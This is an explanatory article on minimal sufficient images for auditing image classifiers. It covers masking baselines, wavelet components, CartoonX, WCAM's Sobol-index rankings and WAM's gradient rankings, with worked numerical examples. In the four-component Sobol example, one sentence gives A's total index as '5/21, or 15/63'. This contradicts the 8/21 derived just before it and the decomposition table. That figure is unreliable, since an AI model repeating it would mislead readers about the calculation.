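# Minimal Sufficient Images: Finding the Parts of a Picture an Image Classifier Needs to Keep Its Prediction

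## What a minimal sufficient image is

A minimal sufficient image is a stripped-down copy of a picture that an image classifier still gives the same label as the original. To make one, researchers blank out parts of the picture, run the classifier on what is left, and look for a small remainder that keeps the label. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the study of why machine-learning models produce their outputs. It is mainly used for auditing, in which a person judges whether the remainder contains the things that should determine the label.

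High accuracy alone does not settle that. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites a cancer classifier that did well on its benchmark but based its decisions on rulers, which appeared in the photographs where dermatologists already suspected cancer. Test scores could not expose the fault because rulers were correlated with cancer in the benchmark data. If the classifier still predicts "cancer" when given only the ruler's pixels, the fault is easy to see.

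### Scores, masks and sufficient sets

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet benchmark. The scores usually work like probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the label. Here, f_c(x) is the score of picture x for class c, shortened to f(x) when only one class matters.

A minimal image shows how little of x the classifier needs to give the same answer. Finding one requires a way to remove parts of x. These parts, called components, can be single pixels, segments such as a patch of sky, or wavelet coefficients, which record how strongly a pattern of a given size is present at a given place. A mask lists which components are kept and which are removed. Because a classifier accepts only a complete grid of pixels, whatever is removed must be replaced with a baseline, which is often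 zero or the average colour and sometimes a blur or generated content.

For a set S of components, x_S denotes the picture with the components in S at their original values and all the others at the baseline. If m_i is 1 for a kept component and 0 for a removed one, and b_i is the baseline value, then component i of x_S is

m_i · x_i + (1 − m_i) · b_i

(Some papers use 1 for removed pixels instead, so it helps to check the convention before comparing formulas.) *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) writes f(x_S) for the score of this altered picture and counts S as enough for the decision when f(x_S) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold fixed beforehand. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) instead calls S a sufficient set if x_S has the same top class as x.

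The two tests can give different results, because with a thousand classes the top label can have a very low score. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph of a washbasin that ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, labels correctly with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of its pixels gets the same label with a confidence of 0.04. That set passes the label test but would fail at any threshold above 0.04. Both tests also depend on the baseline, so a set that is sufficient when the other pixels are replaced with zeros may not be sufficient when they are blurred.

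The whole picture is always sufficient for the label that the classifier gave it, so sufficient sets are interesting only when they are small. "Minimal" covers several degrees of smallness, from a set with no smaller sufficient subset to the first sufficient set found by following a ranking of the picture's parts.

The other extreme is the empty set, because the baseline picture sometimes gets the label before any component is put back. Kelly and Chockler then accept the empty set as the explanation. The procedure of Carter, Mueller and colleagues returns nothing because, they argue, it is hard to say which aspect of a particular input is responsible for a sort of default decision. Minimal images also suit labels that mark the presence of something better than labels that mark its absence. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, which covers brain scans and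 photographs of skin lesions, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) find minimal pixel sets less informative for a scan labelled "no tumour", because masking serves to locate a tumour and there is none to locate.

### One picture from start to finish

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake illustrate the procedure with a photograph of a peacock. The components are pixels and the baseline is zero. Their tool, ReX, splits the picture into four blocks, covers the blocks in every combination, and runs the classifier on each result. ReX gives more credit to blocks that often appear in the combinations labelled "peacock", then cuts the successful combinations into smaller blocks and tests those. By default, it repeats this process twenty times, each with a new random split. Each pixel ends up with a number that approximates its share of responsibility for the label. In this photograph, the high numbers are concentrated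 in one small area.

ReX then starts again from the blank baseline and puts the original pixels back, highest number first, until the classifier returns "peacock". The pixels restored by that point make up the minimal image. Finally, a person judges whether that image is a reasonable basis for the label. A photograph can have more than one minimal image, and ReX found other sets of pixels in this one that also get the label "peacock".

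Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, follow the same steps with wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, so a region can lose its fine detail but keep its coarse shape. Their minimal image of a cat keeps fine detail around the eyes, but the classifier can label their fox without that detail.

The heatmap, a more familiar product of explainable AI, colours each region of a picture by its importance to the output. The popular tools LIME, SHAP and RISE all rank pixels in some such way, but Kelly, Chanchal and Blake point out that none of them directly isolates the pixels sufficient for the label. Suppose the brightest tenth of a heatmap lies over the peacock's neck. The classifier might label that tenth "peacock" when everything else is blank, or it might need half the picture, and the heatmap would look the same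 in either case. The only way to find out is to run the classifier on the reduced picture.

A heatmap is still useful because it can supply the ranking that the ranked method starts from. But a plausible-looking heatmap may give a poor ranking by this standard. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) evaluates common methods for explaining a trained model and concludes that many don't reliably identify sufficient or necessary features.

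### Enough, required and used

Claims that a classifier "needs" or "relies on" part of a picture tend to conflate three questions: whether that part alone is enough to produce the label, whether the classifier would fail to produce the label without it, and whether the classifier uses it when given the whole picture.

A part S of a picture is sufficient if the classifier still gives the same label when everything else is removed, and necessary if removing S from the full picture changes the label. Removing S is the same as keeping only the rest, so S is necessary exactly when the rest is not sufficient.

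An invented example shows how the answers differ. A picture has three components: a peacock's head, its tail and some grass. The classifier adds 0.6 to the "peacock" score if the head, the tail or both are visible, and adds 0.2 if the grass is visible. It gives the label when the score is 0.5 or above. The full picture scores 0.8.

| Part | Score with only this part kept | Score with only this part removed | Enough? | Required? |
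|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Head and tail | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.6 | No | No |

The head is enough for the label but not required, because the tail can take its place. The grass is neither enough nor required, but the classifier still uses it, since it raises the score of every picture it appears in. If the 0.6 came only when head and tail were both visible, each would be required and neither would be enough alone. Carter, Mueller and colleagues treat general versions of these cases. When the score is the maximum over several separate patterns, their method returns each pattern as its own sufficient set, and when the score is the minimum, it returns one set that combines them all.

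In real classifiers, pixels that the label does not depend on can still affect the confidence. Kelly and Chockler also look for sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary, which they call complete. For the washbasin, such a set gets a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole picture, and when it is removed the network labels the remaining pixels "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back to the original 0.6, they had to add further pixels, up to 82% of the image. These added pixels lower the score for "washbasin", even though the network labels them "washbasin" when they appear alone.

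Adding more of the original picture to a sufficient set can change the label. Kelly and Chockler show this with a photograph of a ladybug. The classifier labels a small set of its pixels "ladybug". Adding a few more original pixels (10 in one place in the paper and 20 in another) changes the label to "eft", a young newt, but the full photograph gets the label "ladybug" again. Sufficiency therefore applies only to one particular altered picture and does not carry over to the pictures between it and the original.

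This makes it risky to infer that a classifier uses certain pixels because they are enough for its prediction. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that good performance with one mechanism does not show that the mechanism is necessary or that the system under study uses it. In one of their experiments, networks had to tell closed outlines from open ones. BagNet-33, which can use only local patches of 33 by 33 pixels, got close to 90% right, so local cues were nearly enough for the task. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 99.95%. Funke and colleagues then tested both networks on new pictures in which extra lines obscured the cue they thought BagNet was using. BagNet failed and ResNet-50 still did well, which suggests that ResNet-50 did not depend on that cue. The experiment concerns strategies rather than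 sets of pixels, but the same faulty inference can be made about either.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on sufficiency. Carter, Mueller and colleagues prefer it to necessity. They argue that searching for the smallest set whose removal changes the decision can produce adversarial artefacts, which are odd patterns that are hard to interpret. They also argue that the result, unlike a sufficient set, still depends on the rest of the input. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* treats each notion as incomplete and the two as complementary, which fits the washbasin example better.

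Kasmi and colleagues observe that they can completely hide the background of the cat and the fox without changing the prediction. This shows that the rest of the picture is sufficient or, equivalently, that the background is not a necessary set relative to the baseline used to hide it. The test does not show whether the background would also be sufficient by itself, or whether it affects the score when present.

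### The prediction or the true label

When a classifier mislabels a picture, its prediction differs from the true label, and a researcher has to choose which of the two to explain.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a fox "dog". If the target is the predicted label, the search looks for parts that are enough to get the answer "dog", which helps explain the mistake. If the target is the true label, it looks for parts that would get the answer "fox". Such a set may not exist. The full picture gets "dog", so adding components back one by one could restore the whole picture without ever producing "fox". If the search does find a set for "fox", this suggests that the picture contained evidence for the right answer but other parts outweighed it.

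Kasmi and colleagues use the true label as the target, so their minimal image is one from which the model "can correctly predict the image's label". Kelly, Chanchal and Blake use the model's original top class, as do Carter, Jain and colleagues. The latter trained new classifiers on the retained pixels, and choosing those pixels by the true class would have added information about the right answer to pictures that the original model had got wrong. Both papers also compare the minimal sets behind right and wrong answers, which only makes sense with the prediction as the target. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, avoid the choice by starting only from pictures that the network classifies correctly.

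### Origins

In a 2015 conference paper, Zhou and colleagues adopted an old technique from research on human vision, simplifying a picture to find out what recognition depends on. They removed segments from photographs of scenes one at a time until a network misclassified them, and called the result a "minimal image representation". In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) used minimal recognizable images to study people, and a minute change to such an image can drastically affect whether people recognize it. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) presented sufficient input subsets, which they defined for any black-box model and illustrated with text and DNA as well as images. Kasmi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to wavelet coefficients.

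## Splitting an image into components and rebuilding it

The choice of components limits what a minimal image can reveal. Masking pixels can show that a classifier keeps its prediction without a peacock's tail. Because a mask keeps or removes each pixel whole, however, it cannot show that the classifier needs the tail's colour but not the pattern on its feathers.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) generalize this choice in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*. They write a picture x as R(h), where h is a list of components h_1, ..., h_k and R is the rule that turns the list back into pixels. They apply the same masking formula to h, and the classifier receives the picture that R rebuilds from the masked list.

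If the components are pixels, R changes nothing. If they are segments, each h_i holds all the pixels of one region. If they are wavelet coefficients, R multiplies each coefficient by a small pattern and adds up the results.

### Pixels and segments

Splitting an image into individual pixels gives the finest detail about where the important parts are. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 50,176 of them. But brightness may jump wherever a kept pixel borders a removed one, and if the mask can take any shape, these jumps can form objects that were not in the picture. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a photograph of a barn. A program searched for a small pixel mask that keeps the label "barn", and the mask it found produces an artificial barn whose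 edges do not exist in the photograph. Across 500 ImageNet pictures, unconstrained pixel masks created far more edges that were absent from the original than masks over wavelet coefficients did. A method that adds pixels back in a fixed order has less scope to create false shapes than a free search, but its masks also have borders where false edges can appear.

One common remedy is to force the mask to be smooth, so that it covers a rounded area. A smooth mask cannot separate an object from whatever overlaps it. Kolek and colleagues found that only their own method, which does not work on pixels, separated a harp from the child playing it in a photograph.

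Segments, or superpixels, are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. SLIC, a widely used algorithm, forms them by clustering pixels that are close in both position and colour. When LIME and SHAP explain an image classifier, they usually divide the image into segments first and give each segment one score. A few hundred segments are much easier to search than 50,176 pixels, and a person can make more sense of a patch of fur than of scattered pixels. Segment borders also tend to follow edges in the picture.

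The drawback is that the method divides the image first, without using the classifier. If one segment contains a fox's ear and a strip of the snow behind it, the minimal image must keep both or drop both, so the snow may seem to matter even if the classifier needs only the ear. A sufficient set also can't be smaller than one segment.

Pixels and segments show where a classifier's evidence is in an image, but not its scale. Wavelet coefficients can show both, because each one belongs to a place and a scale. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that found a rooftop solar panel in one aerial photograph but missed the same panel in a less noisy one. A pixel heatmap gave little idea why. When the importance was broken down by scale, the classifier appeared to have relied on noise in the finest details of the first photograph, and the second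 lacked that noise.

### The discrete wavelet transform

A wavelet is a short pattern that rises and falls around zero and fades out towards its ends. The discrete wavelet transform measures how strongly a picture contains stretched and shifted copies of this pattern. It uses a low-pass filter, which averages neighbouring values to keep slow changes in brightness, and a high-pass filter, which takes differences between neighbours to keep abrupt changes. Together the filters produce twice as many numbers as they receive, so the transform discards every second result to restore the original count.

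For one colour channel of a 224 by 224 picture, the steps are:

1. Run both filters along every row and keep every second result. This gives two grids, one of averages and one of differences, each 224 values high and 112 wide.
2. Run both filters down every column of both grids and halve again. There are now four grids of 112 by 112.
3. Set aside the three grids that went through the high-pass filter at least once. They hold the detail coefficients, one grid for vertical edges, one for horizontal edges and one for diagonal structure.
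4. Take the remaining grid, which holds the approximation coefficients and looks like a blurred, half-size copy of the picture, and repeat the steps on it. The second round gives a 56 by 56 approximation and three 56 by 56 grids of coarser detail.

Kasmi and colleagues credit this scheme to a 1989 paper by Stéphane Mallat. Each round doubles the size of the patterns that the coefficients describe. The first round captures details of 1 to 2 pixels, the second 2 to 4 and the third 4 to 8. In an aerial photograph where each pixel covers 20 centimetres, the finest coefficients describe details 20 to 40 centimetres across. In the 2023 paper that introduced the wavelet scale attribution method (WCAM), Kasmi and colleagues use these scales to analyse a classifier's response to a fox. The ear mattered at the finest scale, which captures its fur, and at the next, which captures its outline. The hind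 leg mattered only at 4 to 8 pixels, as an overall shape. A pixel heatmap would have highlighted both areas without showing which scales mattered.

Two rounds of the transform produce 3 × 12,544 fine details, 3 × 3,136 coarser details and 3,136 approximation coefficients. These add up to 50,176, the number of pixels in the original picture. Reversing the transform returns that picture exactly, so any change in a rebuilt picture comes from the mask.

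### A worked example with four pixels

The simplest wavelet is the Haar wavelet, which uses only sums and differences of adjacent pixels. Take this block:

8 6

4 2

One round of the Haar transform turns the four pixels into four coefficients:

- Approximation: (8 + 6 + 4 + 2) / 2 = 10
- Left minus right: (8 − 6 + 4 − 2) / 2 = 2
- Top minus bottom: (8 + 6 − 4 − 2) / 2 = 4
- Diagonal: (8 − 6 − 4 + 2) / 2 = 0

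Adding or subtracting the same coefficients and halving the result recovers each pixel. The top-left pixel is (10 + 2 + 4 + 0) / 2 = 8. The top-right pixel is on the other side of the left-right difference, so the 2 is subtracted, which gives (10 − 2 + 4 − 0) / 2 = 6. Setting some coefficients to zero before rebuilding gives the following blocks.

| Coefficients kept | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
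|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Approximation only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Approximation and top minus bottom | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| The three details only | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

With the approximation alone, the block becomes a flat patch at its average brightness. With the details alone, the average drops to zero and two pixels become negative, which no real pixel can be. In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) handle such values by clipping every rebuilt pixel to the valid range. Here, that would turn the last row into 3, 1, 0 and 0, a nearly black patch with a faint trace of its upper edge. Removing a region's details therefore blurs it, while removing its approximation erases everything but some outlines.

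The zero baseline therefore has a different meaning for each type of coefficient. A zero detail coefficient means that neighbouring pixels do not differ, which is normal in a clear sky or on a painted wall, while a zero approximation coefficient means black. If a mask removes every coefficient for the background, the background turns black, as it would under a pixel mask with a zero baseline, and this unnatural input may itself affect the classifier.

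Black areas are also easy to misread. Kolek and colleagues point out in their rate-distortion paper that a black region in the rebuilt picture could still be relevant if it was black in the original. Readers need the original to tell what the mask removed.

### How coarse the mask is

WCAM, the method behind the minimal images of the cat and the fox, switches coefficients on and off in blocks. It packs all the grids of the transform into a single square of 224 by 224, with the approximation in one corner and the finest details filling three quarters of the area. It then covers this square with a mask of 28 by 28 cells, so each of the 784 cells controls a patch of 8 by 8, or 64, coefficients. The red, green and blue channels share the same mask, so each cell keeps or removes 192 numbers together, and the result cannot show whether colour matters separately from brightness.

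WCAM groups coefficients into cells because the number of classifier runs it needs to rank the cells grows almost in proportion to how many there are. Giving every coefficient its own cell would take about 64 times as many runs. Kasmi and colleagues tried masks between 8 and 32 cells wide. A width of 16 did best on a test of how quickly the score rises as components are added back, but that test ignored scale, and they settled on 28.

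This coarseness affects any count of the coefficients a classifier "needs". Kasmi and colleagues refer to "the n first wavelet coefficients", but they rank cells. If the label returns after 20 cells, the rebuilt picture contains 1,280 coefficients per channel. Perhaps all of them contribute, or perhaps only one in each cell matters and the other 63 are included because they share its cell. The count depends on the classifier, the ranking and the grid, and a finer grid might give a much smaller count.

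Keeping a given share of the coefficients also does not mean keeping the same share of the picture. With the Haar wavelet, a mask cell of the finest details covers 16 by 16 pixels, while a cell of approximation coefficients after two rounds of the transform covers 32 by 32. Kasmi and colleagues put the approximation at 49 cells, which fits a transform of two rounds. Those cells are only 6.25% of the mask, yet keeping only them restores the whole scene at a resolution of 56 by 56. A minimal image that uses 6% of the coefficients could therefore be a small sharp fragment or a blurred view of the whole scene.

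In an experiment with the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), the 2025 successor to WCAM, Kasmi and colleagues optimised masks that set up to 90% of the coefficients to zero while the classifier's score stayed as high as before or rose. That percentage doesn't show how much of the picture is left, which depends on which coefficients remain. For example, dropping every detail in a two-round transform would zero almost 94% of the coefficients and still leave a thumbnail of the entire scene.

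The mask's cells line up less well with the coefficient grids of deeper transforms. The fox's hind leg involves details from a third round, where each grid is 28 coefficients wide, or three and a half cells at the default mask size. Some cells must therefore straddle two grids and mix scales or orientations. For those cells, a claim that one particular scale mattered is less certain.

### Why natural images need few wavelet coefficients

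Most photographs consist of areas where brightness changes slowly, such as skin, sky or a wall, separated by edges. Mathematicians call such pictures piecewise smooth or cartoon-like, and Kolek and colleagues based CartoonX, an optimisation method for finding small sufficient images, on this property. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth area are almost equal, so the detail coefficients, which depend on the differences between them, are close to zero. Large detail coefficients occur mainly along edges and in textures, so a few coefficients hold most of the picture.

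In the four-pixel block, the squares of the pixel values add up to 64 + 36 + 16 + 4 = 120, and so do the squares of the coefficients, 100 + 4 + 16 + 0. The approximation accounts for 100 of the 120. Because the two sums always match for this kind of transform, the squared error from dropping a coefficient is the square of that coefficient. Dropping the 2 gives the block 7, 7, 3, 3, in which each pixel is off by 1 and the total squared error is 4. Image compression therefore keeps the largest coefficients. CartoonX also keeps a limited number of coefficients, but it chooses those that do most to preserve the classifier's output.

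A few coarse coefficients can therefore fill a wide area with a colour or a gentle gradient, whereas an edge takes many fine ones. Kolek and colleagues conclude that any fine detail left in a CartoonX image must be important to the classifier, since the method would otherwise have dropped the coefficients for it, and that detail CartoonX has smoothed away is unimportant. In a photograph of a sports car, for example, it blurs out the dogs and an SUV.

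Drawing conclusions from a blurred region that remains is riskier, since it may have stayed only because keeping it required so few components. In the rate-distortion paper, CartoonX keeps the water around a duck, and the authors take this as evidence that the water gives the classifier context. But when Kolek and colleagues revisited the method in 2022, they regarded many of its blurry areas as irrelevant to the classifier. They added a penalty on the total brightness of the rebuilt picture, and those areas disappeared. The water around the duck could be irrelevant too.

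The choice of components can also change which parts of the image a mask keeps. For a photograph of a snail, a pixel mask kept the inner shell and part of the head, while the CartoonX mask for the same network kept the shell without the head. Both masks came from the same optimisation framework, so much of the difference comes from what each mask could remove, though the settings for noise and mask size also differed.

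Kolek and colleagues also compared wavelet and pixel components on 100 random ImageNet pictures. They kept the most relevant components, replaced the others with random values and measured how far the classifier's output moved. For a given share of components, CartoonX preserved the output better than the pixel-based methods did. When they chose the components at random, wavelets did no better than pixels, which suggests that a compact representation helps only if the ranking picks out the right coefficients.

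### How the choice of wavelet changes the result

Wavelets come in many families, each of which builds the picture from different patterns. Kasmi and colleagues discuss three in connection with WAM. The Haar wavelet has abrupt steps, so a large Haar coefficient suggests a sharp edge or a grid-like structure. Daubechies wavelets are smoother and bring out gradual patterns and fine texture. Biorthogonal wavelets emphasise curves, contours and symmetric shapes. They chose Haar for the solar panels, which have straight borders.

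A statement such as "the classifier relies on edges here" therefore depends partly on which wavelet the researcher picked. According to Kasmi and colleagues, however, the importance of a given scale at a given place doesn't depend on the wavelet. They ran WAM on ImageNet pictures with all three wavelets and report that the results agree to the eighth decimal. With each wavelet, the score averaged 0.422 as coefficients were restored and 0.078 as they were removed. They attribute this agreement to the rebuilt image being the same whichever wavelet is used.

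That is true when every coefficient is present, but a minimal image leaves most of them out, and partial pictures differ between wavelets. Agreement to eight decimals is therefore surprising, and it is weak evidence that minimal images are unaffected by the choice of wavelet. Kolek and colleagues compared wavelets directly for CartoonX, where they normally used a Daubechies wavelet with five rounds of filtering. They found that most wavelets gave consistent results, but Haar produced images made of large squares. The flat block of fives in the worked example is one such square. After five rounds, each square would be 32 pixels wide.

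The squares matter because their borders are edges that the original picture may not have had. Kolek and colleagues prove that masking wavelet coefficients cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous picture. This guarantee does not hold for the Haar wavelet, because its patterns contain jumps. Removing the fine details from a smooth gradient turns it into a series of flat steps. Kasmi and colleagues do not name the wavelet they used for the minimal images of the cat and the fox, so it is unclear how much of the remaining structure comes from the animals and how much from the wavelet's patterns.

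Even smooth wavelets handle edges imperfectly, because the transform has only three orientations and needs many small coefficients to represent a long slanted or curved outline. Shearlets, an extension of wavelets, add elongated patterns at many more angles and can represent such an outline with fewer coefficients. When Kolek and colleagues replaced wavelets with shearlets and changed nothing else in the method, the minimal images became crisper and preserved the classifier's score with less of the picture's information, but the computation took about five times as long.

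## Ranking components by importance

After splitting a picture into components, a method cannot test every possible set of them, since even WCAM's 784 mask cells allow 2^784 sets. Most methods therefore give each component a single number and put the components back in that order. WCAM measures how much the classifier's score varies when random masks alter a cell. WAM uses gradients, and ReX looks for small groups of image parts that keep the label.

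### How WCAM scores its cells

WCAM borrows its numbers from sensitivity analysis, which physicists and economists use to find the inputs that cause most of the variation in a complicated model's output. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, adapted it to image classifiers, with blocks of pixels as components. Kasmi and colleagues then applied the same procedure to wavelet coefficients. For one picture, the steps are:

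1. Draw two tables of numbers between 0 and 1, called A and B. Each has K columns, one per cell, and N rows. Each row is a mask, which WCAM folds into a grid of 28 by 28.
2. For every cell k, make another table, C(k), by copying A and replacing column k with the same column of B.
3. Compute the picture's wavelet transform and apply each mask to it, multiplying the coefficients in each cell by that cell's number.
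4. Invert each altered transform to get an altered picture.
5. Run the classifier on all the altered pictures and record the score for the class of interest.
6. Use the scores to estimate each cell's total Sobol index, and sort the cells by it.

The numbers in the first step come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the range of possible masks more evenly than independent random draws. This should, in theory, give a good estimate from fewer masks, but when Kasmi and colleagues switched WCAM to ordinary random draws, the rankings did about as well on their tests.

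Because mask values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, these masks mostly weaken cells instead of removing them. A typical mask leaves the average cell at about half strength. In a minimal image, however, each cell is either fully present or absent, and most are usually absent. The cells that matter most in a weakened picture may not matter most in a nearly empty one.

Fel and colleagues ran into a related problem when they ranked the words in film reviews. Their masks removed about half the words at a time, often including the ones that determined the classifier's prediction. A simpler method that removed one word at a time gave better rankings. Their method matched it once they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, so the ranking depended partly on how many words each mask removed.

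### First-order and total indices

Let f be the score of an altered picture, M_k the mask value of cell k, and Var(f) the variance of the score across all the random masks. If the mask values M_k are independent, Var(f) splits into separate shares: one for each cell alone, one for each pair of cells beyond what the two cells contribute separately, and so on up to all K cells together. Dividing each share by Var(f) gives its Sobol index, and the indices add up to 1.

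The first-order index is the share that belongs to one cell alone:

S_k = Var( E[f | M_k] ) / Var(f)

Here, E[f | M_k] is the average score when cell k has the value M_k and the other cells vary freely. If this average hardly changes with M_k, the cell has little effect by itself.

The total index adds every share that involves the cell, alone or jointly with others:

S_Tk = E[ Var(f | M_~k) ] / Var(f)

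M_~k stands for the mask values of every cell except k. The formula fixes those values, measures how much the score still varies as cell k changes, and averages the result over all their possible settings. The total index can't be smaller than the first-order index. When the two are equal, the cell does not interact with any other.

WCAM estimates both with formulas that the statistician Michiel Jansen published in 1999. If A_j is row j of table A and V is the variance of the scores from table A, the estimates are:

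S_Tk ≈ (1/2N) · Σ_j [ f(A_j) − f(C(k)_j) ]² / V

S_k ≈ 1 − (1/2N) · Σ_j [ f(B_j) − f(C(k)_j) ]² / V

The first formula compares pairs of masks that differ only in cell k, so any change in the score comes from that cell. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance, which explains the factor of 1/2N. The second formula compares masks that have only cell k in common. The differences between their scores measure the variance that is not due to cell k alone, and subtracting this from the total variance leaves the cell's first-order share.

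Tables A and B and the K tables C(k) each need N classifier runs, for a total of N(K + 2). With 784 cells and 8 rows, WCAM needs 8 × 786 = 6,288 runs per picture. Fel and colleagues used 121 cells and 32 rows, which takes 3,936 runs. Kasmi and colleagues call the amount of computation WCAM's main limitation. Ranking by the total index alone doesn't require table B's scores, but skipping them would save only eight runs.

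With N = 8, each cell's total index depends on only eight squared differences. Kasmi and colleagues chose N = 8 after comparing importance maps made with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rows and testing the rankings on 100 ImageNet pictures. They judged eight rows enough for consistent estimates.

The exact order of WCAM's cells is probably quite noisy, judging from an experiment by Fel and colleagues. They divided each of 500 pictures into 49 blocks and checked how closely a ranking from fewer runs matched one from 10,000 runs. After 1,000 runs, or about 20 rows, the rank correlation was 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. It reached 0.97 only after 7,000 runs. WCAM uses fewer than half as many rows as the 1,000-run ranking and has 16 times as many cells to rank. The components and classifiers differ, so these figures do not carry over directly.

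Sobol indices also have no sign. They are computed from squared differences, so a cell that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it. This is a drawback for finding a minimal image, because restoring a cell that counts against the label could delay the label's return. Fel and colleagues offer a signed variant, which gives a component a negative value if hiding it in the full picture raises the score. They recommend it for pictures with several kinds of object, where hiding an object other than the labelled one may cause most of the variation in the score. On ImageNet pictures, which usually show one main object, the signed ranking did worse than the unsigned one. WCAM uses the unsigned index.

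### A worked example with four components

Suppose a picture of a peacock has four components, the head (A), the neck (B) and two patches of the tail (C and D). The classifier still predicts the original label when (A or B) and (C or D) are present. Each mask keeps each component with probability one half. A mask scores 1 if the classifier predicts the original label and 0 if it does not.

At least one of A and B is present with probability 3/4, and the same is true of C and D. The label therefore returns with probability 9/16, and the variance of the score is 9/16 × 7/16 = 63/256.

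The first-order index of A is found by comparing the average score with and without A. When A is present, the label needs only C or D, so the average is 3/4. When A is absent, the label also needs B, and the average drops to 3/8. The two cases are equally likely, and each average lies 3/16 from the overall mean of 9/16, so their variance is 9/256. Dividing this by the total variance of 63/256 gives a first-order index of 1/7.

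A's total index is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when B, C and D are fixed. A can then change the score only if B is absent and at least one of C and D is present, which has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. In those cases the score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. Otherwise the variance is 0. The average is therefore 3/8 × 1/4 = 24/256, and dividing by the total variance of 63/256 gives 24/63 = 8/21.

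B, C and D have the same two indices as A because all four have the same role in the rule. The first-order indices add up to 4/7, so the remaining 3/7 of the variance comes from interactions. The total indices add up to 32/21, which is more than 1 because every interaction counts once for each component involved.

The total index of A is 5/21, or 15/63, larger than its first-order index. This gap shows that A's effect depends heavily on other components, but not which ones. The full decomposition does show it:

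| Share of the variance involving A | Size |
|---|---|
| A alone | 9/63 |
| A with B | 9/63 |
| A with C | 1/63 |
| A with D | 1/63 |
| The three groups of three that include A | 3/63 |
| All four | 1/63 |

Most of the gap comes from the interaction between A and its duplicate, B. The total index adds this share to the others, so a ranking that reports only 8/21 for every component does not show which of them duplicate each other. If the method broke the tie alphabetically, it would restore A and B first, which would not bring back the label, although restoring A and C would.

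Estimating the share of every pair would help, but WCAM's 784 cells form 306,936 pairs. Even with pair shares, Sobol indices can show that two components interact but not whether they work only together or can replace each other. In a picture with just two components, each has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, whether the label needs both components or either one is enough.

Fel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from one of their examples than their maps support. For a picture of a lynx, they compare the first-order and total maps and conclude that the "lynx tips" (presumably the tips of its ears) matter only if an eye is also visible. The gap between the two maps can show that the tips interact with something, but Fel and colleagues would need to test the tips and the eye together to show that it is the eye.

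With only eight rows, the tie could also be broken by chance. When a mask redraws only A, the label changes with probability 3/16. Across eight independent rows, there is a 19% chance that the label never changes and A's total index is estimated as zero. WCAM should rarely miss an important cell altogether, because the classifier's real scores vary continuously and quasi-random masks are more evenly spread. However, small differences between cells may not be meaningful.

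### WAM's gradient rankings

WAM, which Kasmi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is much cheaper. It relies on the gradient, which records how fast the score would change if each coefficient changed very slightly. A neural network can compute the gradient for all its inputs in one backward pass, which works back from the score through each layer. WAM extends this pass by one step, through the rule R that turns the coefficients h back into pixels. The basic importance of coefficient h_i is the size of its slope:

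| ∂f(R(h)) / ∂h_i |

WAM scores every coefficient in one pass, so it does not have to group them into cells of 64. However, it needs access to the inside of the network, whereas WCAM needs only the network's output.

Slopes at a single point can be misleading. They often fluctuate sharply from one coefficient to the next, and Fel and colleagues note that they can vanish when the score is close to its maximum. In that case, a component may be essential even though a tiny change to it doesn't affect the score. WAM therefore has two more elaborate forms.

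The smoothed form adds random noise to the picture, transforms the noisy copy and computes the gradient. It repeats this with new noise n times and averages the results:

(1/n) · Σ_j ∂f(R(h̃_j)) / ∂h̃_j

where h̃_j holds the coefficients of the j-th noisy copy. The user chooses both n and the strength of the noise.

The path-integrated form follows the picture from a baseline to its full state and adds up the slopes on the way. With a baseline of zero, the importance of h_i is

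h_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f(R(αh)) / ∂h_i dα

where α rises from 0 to 1. The values for all the coefficients add up to the difference between the full picture's score and the baseline's score, a property known as completeness. Kasmi and colleagues restrict their proof to smooth wavelets and exclude the Haar wavelet. This restriction looks unnecessary for digital pictures, because the discrete transform rebuilds each pixel by adding multiples of coefficients, which poses no problem for gradients whichever wavelet is used.

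According to Kasmi and colleagues, the smoothed form highlights the important places within each scale, while the path-integrated form shows how much each scale matters compared with the others. They recommend the smoothed form for finding the patterns behind a particular class and the path-integrated form for studying how much a classifier depends on coarse or fine structure. They averaged 1,000 path-integrated explanations and found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than versions trained to resist adversarial changes to their input.

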